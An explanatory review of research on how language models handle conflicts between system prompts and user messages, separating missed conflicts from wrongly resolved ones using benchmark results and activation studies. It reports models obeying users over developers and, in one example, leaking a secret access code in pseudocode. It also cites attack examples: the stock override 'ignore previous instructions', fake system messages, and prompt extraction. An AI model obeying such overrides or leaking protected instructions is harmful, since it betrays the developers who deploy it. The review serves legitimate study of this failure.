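# Do language models miss instruction conflicts or resolve them wrongly? Detection and resolution failures in following the instruction hierarchy

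## System prompts, user messages and the order of priority between them

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it to the end. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and usually more than one party gives the model instructions. The company that builds an application writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places before every conversation. The user then types messages. When the two conflict, meaning that no single response can satisfy both, the model should follow the system prompt. Researchers call this ranking of sources the instruction hierarchy.

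Models often do what the user asked instead. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used models on tasks with conflicting instructions, and every model did markedly worse than on the same tasks without the conflict. To find out what goes wrong, we need to know what the model receives and what it should do with it.

### What the model receives

Before a conversation reaches the model, software converts all its messages into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It inserts special tokens, called role markers, to show where each system prompt, user message, earlier model reply and tool output starts. A tool output is text returned by a web search or another program the model has called. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the format of most modern chat models.

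The application sets each message's role. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the model generates the content of its messages but never assigns a role. A user who types a paragraph made to look like a system message has still written a user message. The model may not treat it as a user message, however, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) includes fake system messages among the attacks used to test its model.

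A role marker is just another token in the sequence, and nothing in the usual design of a language model gives text after a system marker more weight than text after a user marker. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that models have no mechanism for enforcing an order of priority between sources. Wallace and colleagues compare the situation to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, no matter who wrote it.

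So models have to learn the priority in training, from examples in which the system prompt overrides the user message. Some models saw few such examples. Zhang and colleagues cite models that do not support system messages, that do not distinguish them from user messages, or that saw little variety in them during training.

### Who writes the instructions

In Wallace and colleagues' scheme, only the application's developer can write the system message. OpenAI has since split this role, so that system messages come from OpenAI and developer messages come from the customer who builds an application on its models. User messages come from the people who use the application. Much of the research literature uses "system prompt" for the developer's standing instructions, which OpenAI now calls a developer message. The label hardly matters when developer and user instructions conflict, since system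 and developer messages both outrank user messages.

System prompts typically set the model's role, task, output format and some safety rules, and Zhang and colleagues stress that these should hold for the whole interaction. Developers want this for practical reasons. Software often reads the model's output and, as OpenAI points out, needs it in a precise format, so a user who gets the model to reply in a chatty paragraph can break the application. A system prompt may also contain a secret, such as a PIN, that the model must not reveal. And a business does not want its sales bot to comply when a user tells it to ignore previous instructions and sell a car for $1, an example from Wallace and colleagues.

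Many conflicts arise without any attack. Users generally do not see the system prompt and, as OpenAI notes, may not know that it exists, so a user might ask for a short answer without knowing that the developer has asked for a long one. Zhang and colleagues expect fewer conflicts where users can edit the system prompt themselves, and they expect those conflicts to be mostly accidental.

Developers sometimes blur the roles themselves. Wallace and colleagues observe that developers building a summarizing tool typically paste the command to summarize and the text into one message, with no marker between the two. They suggest putting the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message.

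### Where the ranking comes from

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that is "aligned" with the higher-ranking ones, as when a user asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. It should ignore a "misaligned" instruction if it can, and refuse only if it can't otherwise proceed. An instruction can be misaligned without conflicting with a higher-ranking one, as when a user asks the car-sales bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation from fluid dynamics, which nobody told it to avoid.

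For aligned instructions, they split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. This training made the model considerably more robust to attacks. Because the ideal responses in the training data often contain no sign of a conflict, a model can handle a conflict perfectly without mentioning it.

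The following month OpenAI published a first draft of its behavior policy, in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and it has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the main change to the ranking, in September 2025, when the company renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root" and raised it above "System", which until then had the same authority. The order from that revision on is:

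1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that no message can override.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds the application.
4. User: instructions from whoever uses it.
5. Guideline: defaults in the Spec that context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool outputs, the model's own messages, and quoted text.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

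The current order of message roles, from highest to lowest priority, is system, developer, user, tool, and Guo and colleagues use the same order. Higher-ranking instructions can still delegate authority to a tool output, and OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants.

Instructions of equal rank can also conflict, in which case OpenAI gives priority to the later message. Because the user's message comes after the system prompt, a model that fails to distinguish who wrote what and treats all messages as equal in rank will follow the user by applying this rule.

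### The rule, one instruction at a time

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, state the hierarchy formally. Their order is system, user, conversation history, tool. They collect the instructions in a conversation into a set I, in which each instruction inherits the rank of the message it came from. Two instructions conflict if following one would violate the constraints that the other imposes. The active set A contains the instructions the model should obey:

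A = { i in I : no j in I both outranks i and conflicts with i }

In other words, an instruction is active unless a conflicting instruction of higher rank overrides it.

Which instructions belong in I depends on the context. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. The question is only material to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but if the user wants the model to answer them, it becomes an instruction to reveal the release date, which conflicts with the system prompt.

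The notation also gives each message a single instruction component, so a message with several requests must be split before the rule can treat them separately. OpenAI describes a procedure that works on individual instructions, in which the model first gathers all the candidate instructions in the conversation, then filters out the ones that do not apply.

A small case shows why the grain matters. Suppose the system prompt asks for at least 10 sentences in every response, and the user asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than 5 sentences. There are three instructions here:

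- S: write at least 10 sentences (system).
- U1: write a blog post about Japan (user).
- U2: write fewer than 5 sentences (user).

The request for a blog post about Japan (U1) is compatible with the system prompt's minimum of 10 sentences (S), so U1 stays active. The user's limit of fewer than 5 sentences (U2) conflicts with S, which has higher priority. The active set is therefore S and U1, and the compliant response is a blog post about Japan with at least 10 sentences. A post of 4 sentences would violate the hierarchy, and a compromise of 7 would meet neither length requirement. Refusing would also be wrong, because the model can follow both S and U1.

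All this assumes that the developer's sentence count is a firm requirement. A real developer might have meant it only as a default, and OpenAI asks models to respect the intent of an instruction as well as its letter. Researchers usually want to avoid this ambiguity in their test cases, and countable limits on the output help.

Guo and colleagues formalize the hierarchy differently, with a running set of acceptable responses. They start from B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. Each role i contributes a set Cᵢ, the responses that would satisfy its constraints:

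Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each role can further narrow the set of acceptable responses, but its constraints are ignored if they would leave the set empty. In the Japan example, B₁ is the set of all responses with at least 10 sentences, and the user's set C₂ contains blog posts about Japan with fewer than 5 sentences. The two sets don't overlap, so B₂ equals B₁. This discards the user's whole message, including the topic, so ten sentences about tax law would be acceptable.

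Guo and colleagues surely don't intend this, since they describe the rule in prose as ignoring the conflicting instructions. The problem is easy to fix by giving U1 and U2 a set each. Intersecting B₁ with the blog posts about Japan leaves plenty of responses, so U1 stays. Intersecting the result with the responses under 5 sentences leaves none, so U2 is dropped, and the answer matches the active set. The problem doesn't come up in their training data, because the program that grades each response checks only the higher-ranking instruction.

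The running set has one advantage over the active set, which compares instructions only in pairs. Suppose a system prompt asks for at least 10 sentences and at most 50 words, and a user wants every sentence to have at least 8 words. A response can satisfy any two of these instructions but not all three, since 10 sentences of at least 8 words make at least 80 words. The pairwise rule finds no conflict and leaves all three active, while the running set correctly drops the user's instruction. When just two instructions conflict, like those over sentence counts, the rules agree as long as one applies them to single instructions.

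### Missed, or overruled?

Besides the final response, researchers can examine a model's activations and, in reasoning models, its reasoning trace. A language model computes each new token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the sequence. Any information the model has extracted from the conversation must be in these activations in some form. The reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Kariyappa and Suh treat it as evidence about a failure, but not as an infallible record of the underlying computation.

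Suppose the model returns a four-sentence post about Japan. It may have missed the developer's instruction to write ten sentences, or failed to detect that this instruction and the user's can't both be followed. Or it may have detected the conflict and followed the user's instruction anyway. The first two are failures to detect the conflict, and the third is a failure to resolve it correctly.

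## How a missed conflict differs from a wrongly resolved one

Take the four-sentence post about Japan again. To write a compliant post instead, the model has to do five things:

1. Recover both length instructions from the conversation.
2. Register that no post can satisfy both.
3. Know that the minimum of 10 sentences came from the system prompt and the limit of fewer than 5 from the user.
4. Apply the order of priority, which drops the user's limit.
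5. Carry out that decision by writing at least 10 sentences.

A correct response normally depends on all five steps, though a model need not carry them out in this order or as separate operations. An error at step 1 or 2 is a detection failure, an error at step 4 is a resolution failure, and an error at step 5 is a realization failure. In a realization failure, for example, the model's reasoning may end with a plan to write 10 sentences, but the response has 4.

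Kariyappa and Suh sort failures by reading reasoning traces, but they divide them differently. Their "conflict resolution failure" covers steps 2 to 4, so it includes a trace in which the model quotes both length limits without identifying the conflict between them.

In a realization failure, the model makes the right decision but does not carry it out. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, a system prompt contains a secret access code and an instruction not to reveal it, and the user asks for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model writes in its reasoning that the response must not contain the access code, but then translates the whole system prompt into pseudocode, including the access code.

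A realization failure doesn't have to favor the user. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of instructions that operate on each other. For instance, the system prompt instructs the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user instructs it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. Some responses matched neither correct output, and in eight of nine models, most of these correctly stated which task to do but then gave a wrong answer. Some of the tasks are fiddly, such as sorting every character of a message by its code number, so many of these errors are probably slips in handling text.

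### Losing track of who said what

Step 3 is on the border between detection and resolution. Suppose a model registers that the two length limits clash but has lost track of who set which. It might treat them as equal in rank and follow the later one, which is the user's. This is a resolution failure by definition, because the model registered the conflict. But as in a detection failure, the model lacks a fact about the conversation. It may already know the order of priority, and more training on that order would not supply the missing fact.

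Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, may be a real case of a model that notices conflicts but doesn't resolve them reliably. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as JSON against plain prose. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of its replies, more than twice as often as any other model, but even in those replies its choice of side was close to a coin flip. Its chat format has no separate system role, so the software pastes the system prompt into the user's turn, and no role marker separates the two instructions.

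A model can also give correct answers while confusing roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on Wallace and colleagues'. They gave it system prompts with rules about when to refuse, then inserted a command to ignore those rules. The model refused 99.8% of the time when the command was in the user's message, as it should. It also refused 99.2% of the time when the command was in the system prompt, where it carried the developer's authority. Before fine-tuning, the model had refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so the training made it less sensitive to the source. For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues avoided conversations in which users can give valid instructions, because a failure there could come from confusing the roles or from missing the conflict.

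### Four senses of "detect"

Even without the problem of sources, "the model detected the conflict" can mean at least four things:

- Researchers can read the conflict from the model's activations, usually with a linear probe (a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations).
- That internal information influences the response.
- The model reports the conflict when someone asks about it.
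- The model acknowledges the conflict, meaning that it mentions it unprompted.

Each of these can happen without the next one on the list.

Researchers can sometimes read a signal in a model's activations that hardly influences its response. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflict trials. The best probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. They then steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it generated a response. On a subset of four conflicts, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent responses without steering. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to 15.6%, while steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. How well a direction separates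 the outcomes is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects them. The probes were also trained to predict which instruction wins, using only examples that contained a conflict, so they can't show whether the model detects that a conflict exists.

A model can also report an internal state poorly even when that state influences its response. The best example comes from conflicts over facts. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B false suggestions, such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how strongly the model's activations represented each of the two rival answers as it reasoned. When they amplified one answer's representation, the model's final preference shifted toward that answer in 76% to 83% of trials. They also showed the model 30 labeled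 examples and asked it to rate the strength of each representation on a three-point scale. Its ratings were correct only 46% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The gap between reporting a conflict when asked and acknowledging it during a task is much better documented. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five models system prompts that assigned two opposing personas, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When they asked whether the personas were compatible, 96% of responses raised the conflict, although only 33% called the personas incompatible and the rest mentioned a tension. When they gave the models an ordinary task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, half the responses didn't mention any tension. All eight pairs of personas were opposed, so we don't know how often the models would report a tension between compatible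 ones.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did include instructions without conflicts, and found a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms, but alerted users to conflicts in only 45% of cases. In both studies the conflicting instructions had equal authority, so neither shows how the models would rank a system prompt against a user's message.

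A model can also resolve a conflict correctly without acknowledging it. Of the eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-31B showed the largest increase in compliance when an instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message, yet it commented on the conflict in only 4.1% of its replies.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose we settle on one sense of "detect". The rate at which a model follows the user in conflicts then splits into two parts:

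P(follow user) = P(detect) · P(follow user | detect) + P(miss) · P(follow user | miss)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(follow user | miss) is the share of missed conflicts in which the model follows the user.

In an invented example with two models, Model A detects 30% of conflicts. It follows the user in 20% of the conflicts it detects and 77% of the conflicts it misses. Model B detects 95% of conflicts and follows the user 60% of the time whether it detects them or not.

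A: 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.77 = 0.06 + 0.539 ≈ 0.60

B: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60

A benchmark that scores final answers would give A and B the same result, but they need different fixes. If both detected every conflict, A would follow the user only 20% of the time, and B would still do so 60% of the time. If instead both obeyed the system prompt in every conflict they already detect, the rate of following the user would fall only to 54% for A but to 3% for B.

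In general, perfect detection lowers the rate of following the user by

P(miss) · [P(follow user | miss) − P(follow user | detect)]

This is 0.70 × 0.57, or about 40 percentage points, for A and zero for B, since detection makes no difference to what B does. A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model uses what it detects.

The calculation assumes that A would resolve newly detected conflicts as well as those it detects now. This may overestimate how well A would do, because if A currently detects only blatant conflicts, the subtler ones might also be harder to resolve.

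The numbers also depend on what we count as detection. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, P(detect) would be 96% if we counted what models report when asked, and 50% if we counted what they mention during a task. The formula also combines resolution and realization failures in P(follow user | detect). To separate them, we would need to know what the model had decided before it answered.

### What each failure predicts

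In a pure case, each failure should leave its own pattern across different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Detection failure | Resolution failure | Realization failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Follows the user | Follows the user | Follows the user, or neither side |
| Wording that makes the clash plainer | Compliance rises | Little change | Little change |
| Direct question about the conflict | Model denies it or omits an instruction | Model reports it | Model reports it and ranks the sources correctly |
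| Reasoning trace | Omits an instruction or the clash | Notes the clash, picks the user | Notes the clash, picks the system prompt |
| Activations | No sign of a conflict that affects the response | Signs of a conflict and of a choice for the user | Signs of a conflict and of a choice for the system prompt |
| Warning that a conflict exists, without naming a winner | Compliance rises | Little change | Little change |

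Asking a model directly whether its instructions conflict may lead it to find a conflict that it missed while working on the task. A "yes" therefore doesn't rule out a detection failure, although a "no" suggests one.

### When the system prompt sets only a default

If the developer in the Japan example meant the 10 sentences only as a default, there is no conflict, and the four-sentence post is correct. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a similar case, in which a model should normally roast a user who requests it, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse.

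Suppose, though, that the developer meant the minimum to be firm and the model treated it as a default the user could change. Under that reading the two instructions don't conflict, so the error is a detection failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions both lengths and explains why it chose the user's.

Models may well read instructions about style this way. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested conflicts between stored notes about a user's preferences and a developer's procedures, with neither ranked above the other. Llama-3.3-70B followed the developer in 81% of conflicts over facts, 84% over procedure and 97% over permissions, but only 32% over format. Pandey suggests that training may have taught the model to treat style as the user's to decide. Adding a line that gave the developer's procedures absolute precedence raised the figure for format to 83%.

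This matters because tests of the instruction hierarchy rely heavily on format and style, which a program can check. Stating that the user cannot change the instruction is one way to test for the misreading. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried a system prompt that stated it had absolute priority over user input. It raised the system compliance rate of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 27 percentage points compared with the bare instruction, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. So mistaking the instruction for a default that the user can change can't explain much of Llama-3.1-8B's noncompliance. It could explain some of gpt-oss-20b's, although emphatic wording also makes an instruction harder to overlook.

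### When nothing registers the conflict

A deeper objection is that a network might have no step that detects a conflict. Each instruction could influence the next token separately, and the model would follow whichever had the stronger effect.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured pushes of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. For the first token of each reply, Zeng added up how much each instruction raised or lowered that token's score through the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. In 25.61% of conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed the score in opposite directions. Zeng calls this "conflict detection", but the network can add opposing pushes together without representing anywhere that they oppose each other.

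Pandey similarly hypothesizes that when two instructions are about equally prominent, the model's output blends both continuations, and small variations determine the choice. If so, the model's choices should be less consistent when its internal tendencies conflict more. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations* reports a correlation of this kind in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared internal signals for rule-based and outcome-based ethics and found that the model's choices varied more when these signals disagreed (r = 0.362). Harder scenarios could produce the same pattern, so the correlation is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

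Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues offer evidence that something more than competition is going on. At each point in the model's reasoning, they take the shares of layers, a and b, from which they can decode each of the two rival answers, and compute a conflict score:

c = a · b · (1 − |a − b|)

The score is high only when both answers are strong and similarly so. With a and b both at 0.8, it is 0.64; if b falls to 0.2, it drops to 0.064. Llama-3.3-70B was then given a rule about whom to trust in a conflict. When the rule favored the user, the model adopted the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When the rule favored the model's own knowledge, it did so in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. The model thus followed the rule more often when conflict was high, as we would expect if it detected the conflict and applied the rule.

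But competition between answers could produce this pattern on its own. If a stated rule only adds weight to one answer, it will change the outcome more easily when the answers are nearly tied than when one is far ahead. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would take further analysis of how the network works.

We can distinguish the two failures by what an intervention would change, whether the model has a dedicated conflict detector or only competing influences on its output. Suppose we tell the model that two instructions conflict, but not which should win. If it then follows the system prompt, the original error was a detection failure. If it still follows the user's instruction, but would follow the system prompt once we corrected its ranking of the two, the error was a resolution failure. Under this definition, calling an error a detection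 failure means that pointing out the conflict would fix it, without implying that a particular event occurred inside the model.

Such an intervention can target activations as well as text. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that process images, builds steering vectors by subtracting the average activations in one condition from those in another. The vectors can compare conflict with no conflict, or following the image with following prior knowledge. A test for detection failures needs the first comparison, because a vector built from the second could directly change which source the model follows.

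Steering also needs to work in both directions. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several entities, steered a model as it answered whether descriptions conflicted. Adding one type of vector made "yes" more likely and subtracting it made "yes" less likely, as we would expect if the vector carried information about the conflict. Another type made "yes" more likely whether it was added or subtracted, which suggests the steering was merely degrading the model.

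## What final answers show: benchmarks of conflicting instructions

Most studies of the instruction hierarchy score only the final answer. They give a model a system prompt and a user message that conflict, then check which instruction the response satisfies. This measures how often models follow the wrong instruction, and a well-designed benchmark can also show that the model was able to follow the right one. The final answer is much weaker evidence of whether the model missed the conflict or resolved it wrongly.

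### Inability or failure to prioritize?

A model that writes four sentences when the system prompt asks for ten might simply be bad at counting sentences. IHEval, the benchmark on which all 13 tested models did markedly worse under conflict, controls for this. Zhang and colleagues assembled 3,538 examples across nine tasks, which cover format rules, language tasks such as translation, password protection and tool use. They ran every task in three settings:

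- Reference: one user message contains all the instructions, and none of them conflict.
- Aligned: the same instructions come from different roles, such as a format rule in the system prompt and a request in the user message, still without conflict.
- Conflict: the lower-ranking message also contains an instruction that is incompatible with the higher-ranking one.

The drop from reference to aligned measures how much performance falls when instructions are spread across roles, and the further drop from aligned to conflict measures how much more it falls when those instructions conflict.

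| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 55.6 | 11.3 |

LLaMA-3.1-70B was as good at the tasks as GPT-4o, so inability to do them can't explain why it did so much worse when instructions conflicted. It also scored 11 points higher than LLaMA-3.1-8B in the reference setting, but less than 3 points higher in the conflict setting.

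The averages obscure some cases where a model does a task poorly even without a conflict. In one task, the model fetches a web page with a tool and then processes the text. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 89.0 on this task in the reference setting but only 20.3 in the aligned setting, so most of its difficulty there did not come from conflicting instructions.

These scores also average several measures, including word overlap with a correct translation and the share of attacks resisted, so GPT-4o's 70.0 doesn't mean that it followed the higher-ranking instruction in 70% of conflicts. The conflict setting isolates failures to prioritize, but these include both missed conflicts and wrongly resolved ones.

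### What the wrong answers look like

Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors by type, partly by hand and partly with another language model. The tested model followed only the conflicting instruction in 87% of errors on format rules and 61% on the three language tasks. In one language task, the system prompt contains an instruction to list the verbs in the user's message, which opens with a request to translate a passage into Spanish. The table's examples come from this task, but its percentages cover all three language tasks.

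| Answer | Share of errors | Instructions the model must have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Translates the passage | 61% | The user's |
| Lists verbs, but skips those in the user's instruction | 18% | The system prompt's |
| Lists the verbs in Spanish | 10% | Both |
| Does both tasks | 9% | Both |
| Does neither task | 1% | Unclear |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most errors to models "misidentifying the conflicting lower-priority instruction as the primary task". That may be right, but we can't tell from the answers. A model would give the same plain Spanish translation if it had lost track of the system prompt by the time it answered, if it had noticed both instructions and followed the later one, or if it had ranked the system prompt higher and still followed the user.

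Claude 3 Sonnet's answer, a list of verbs in Spanish, is more informative. The model must have picked up both instructions, because the list of verbs comes from the system prompt and the Spanish from the user. Zhang and colleagues think it mistook the instructions for compatible ones, which would be a detection failure. But a model that detected the conflict might give the same answer as a compromise, and so might a model in which each instruction affects the output separately and nothing compares them.

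When a model does both tasks, it's debatable whether there was a conflict to detect. In the milder version of the test, the user asks for a translation without ruling out other output, so a list of verbs followed by a translation follows both instructions. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error because it gives the user's request equal priority, and because the developer of a single-purpose tool may not want it to answer unrelated requests. That is a sensible view of what developers want, but doing both tasks isn't evidence that the model missed an incompatibility.

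Some of the errors in the table's second row may not be failures of prioritization. The correct list covers the whole user message, including verbs in the translation request such as "translate". A model that ignores the request and lists only the verbs in the passage loses points, even though Wallace and colleagues trained a model to ignore misaligned instructions. In IHEval's own example, the correct list has seven verbs, four of them from the passage. An answer with only those four has perfect precision (every verb it lists is correct) but a recall of only 4/7 (it lists four of the seven correct verbs). Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 8/11, or about 73%. Answers of this type made up about a third of all errors on the verb task.

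### Stricter wording and later messages

Zhang and colleagues also wrote stricter versions of many instructions. In another language task, the system prompt asks for a Spanish translation and the user asks for the solution to a math problem. The average score across models was 28.3 with the ordinary versions of both instructions. It rose to 50.6 when the system prompt told the model to translate the entire message, including all instructions, and output nothing else. It fell to 10.4 when the user instead asked for only the solution.

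The fall is hard to explain if models mostly miss conflicts. Asking for only the solution makes the conflict more obvious, because a response can no longer satisfy both instructions by including a translation and a solution, yet models complied less. But the wording also makes the user's demand more forceful. The scoring may also explain part of the fall, since a response with both a translation and a solution would earn some credit for overlap, and the strict request discourages such responses.

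The rise is no easier to interpret, because the stricter system prompt makes the conflict more obvious and tells the model how to handle it. It could therefore correct a failure of detection or of resolution. A general statement of the priority order, by contrast, barely changed the scores.

The position of the conflicting instruction also made a large difference. In conversations with two user turns, six models averaged 59.5 on following the system prompt's format when only the first turn contained the conflicting instruction, but 17.7 when both turns did. When the latest user message set the required format and the conflicting instruction came earlier, they averaged 84.2, close to their average of 85.9 without any conflict. These scores are consistent with models following the latest message, which they can do without noticing a conflict.

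### Simpler conflicts

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, used conflicts so simple that a program can tell exactly which side won. The blog post about Japan is one of theirs. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions:

- respond in English, or in French
- use all capitals, or all lowercase
- write at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
- write at least 10 sentences, or fewer than 5
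- include two given keywords, or avoid them
- use the word "like" at least five times, or fewer than two

Each instruction in a pair appears in the system prompt in turn, which makes 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. In the plain setup, the system prompt contains one instruction, and the user message contains the task and the opposing instruction.

The six models followed a single instruction 80% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When instructions conflicted in the plain setup, the models' system compliance rates ranged from 6.8% to 47.0%. When Geng and colleagues rewrote the same conflicts at greater length, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 20.3% to 41.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 47.0% to 35.8%.

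A rate near 50% is less impressive than it looks. A model that ignored roles and always wrote in lowercase would still comply in half the conflicts over capitals, because the lowercase instruction is in the system prompt half the time. To measure such preferences, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, in both orders, and calculated the constraint bias:

CB = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

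R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the model satisfies each of the two instructions. A bias of 0 means no preference, and a bias of 0.5 means that the model satisfies one instruction three times as often as the other. Many of the biases were larger than 0.5.

All six models preferred to write posts in lowercase, with at least 10 sentences and without the keywords. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoring fewer than 50 words and Llama-3.1-8B more than 300. So a model that writes 12 sentences when the system prompt asks for at least 10 may be following its own preference rather than giving the system prompt priority. GPT-4o's 47.0% doesn't by itself show that roles made any difference, and the much lower rates of the Llama and Qwen models suggest that they tend to do whatever the user asked for.

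### A minimum for resolution failures

Geng and colleagues also used a language model to find acknowledgments of the conflict, removed them, and scored what remained. The last three columns below cover only responses that acknowledged the conflict.

| Model | System compliance rate | Acknowledged the conflict | Then followed the system prompt | Then followed the user | Then satisfied neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
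| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 15.9% | 20.4% | 50.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 2.7% | 50.0% | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 2.2% | 46.2% | 0.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 12.0% | 47.9% | 0.7% | 51.4% |

A response that acknowledges the conflict and then follows only the user looks like a resolution failure. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of such responses is

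0.203 × 0.377 ≈ 0.077

so at least 7.7% of its responses were resolution failures. This assumes that the model registered the conflict before it chose a side, which may be false where the acknowledgment comes at the end of the response. A few of these cases could also be realization failures, though a model that has decided to write in French is unlikely to produce a whole response in English by accident.

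Llama-3.1-70B failed to comply in 85.8% of conflicts, so this minimum accounts for only about 9% of its failures, and the rest could be of any kind.

We can also estimate how well the model did when it didn't mention the conflict, if we take both rates to come from the same 1,200 prompts:

(0.142 − 0.203 × 0.307) / (1 − 0.203) ≈ 0.10

Llama-3.1-70B thus followed the system prompt in about 31% of the conflicts it acknowledged and 10% of the others. The gap could mean that noticing a conflict helps, but the model may just comment more often on the kinds of conflict it handles better anyway. Even if it had done as well on every conflict as on those it acknowledged, it would still have failed to follow the system prompt in about 69% of them.

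GPT-4o, by contrast, almost never followed the user after acknowledging a conflict, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. But it followed the system prompt in only 47.9% of the cases where it acknowledged a conflict, and the same calculation gives 46.9% for conflicts it didn't mention.

In the remaining half of its acknowledged conflicts, GPT-4o satisfied neither instruction. These cases include attempts to follow both, such as mixing upper and lower case or adding a translation. They may also include requests for clarification, which count as acknowledgments but can leave no answer to score. Some could be realization failures, in which GPT-4o tried to write ten sentences but miscounted. A miscount scores the same as a deliberate compromise of seven sentences.

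### Why silence doesn't show a missed conflict

Llama-3.1-70B left about 80% of conflicts unacknowledged, but it may have noticed some of them. Training like Wallace and colleagues' can teach a model not to mention conflicts that it notices. IHEval's scoring also tolerates only a brief opening remark, and only on some tasks, and a model that asks the user for clarification loses points. A comment can even break the instruction the model is trying to follow, such as a limit of 50 words or a requirement to write only in French.

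The acknowledgment rates suggest that models can detect a conflict without mentioning it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged 2.7% of conflicts and Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged 15.9%, yet Claude followed the system prompt three times as often as Llama. If models acknowledged every conflict they detected, Claude would be missing most of the conflicts that a much weaker model detects. More likely, the two models differ in how readily they comment on their instructions.

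The final answers therefore don't show whether resolution failures make up only 7.7% of Llama-3.1-70B's responses, nearly all of those in which it followed the user, or something in between.

### Results from 2026

The models in both benchmarks are from 2024, and the best current ones do far better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. On 499 conflicts between system and user, average compliance was 84.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, and Qwen 3 235B, an open model, scored 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average success rate was 96.6%, so inability to follow the instructions again explains little of the shortfall.

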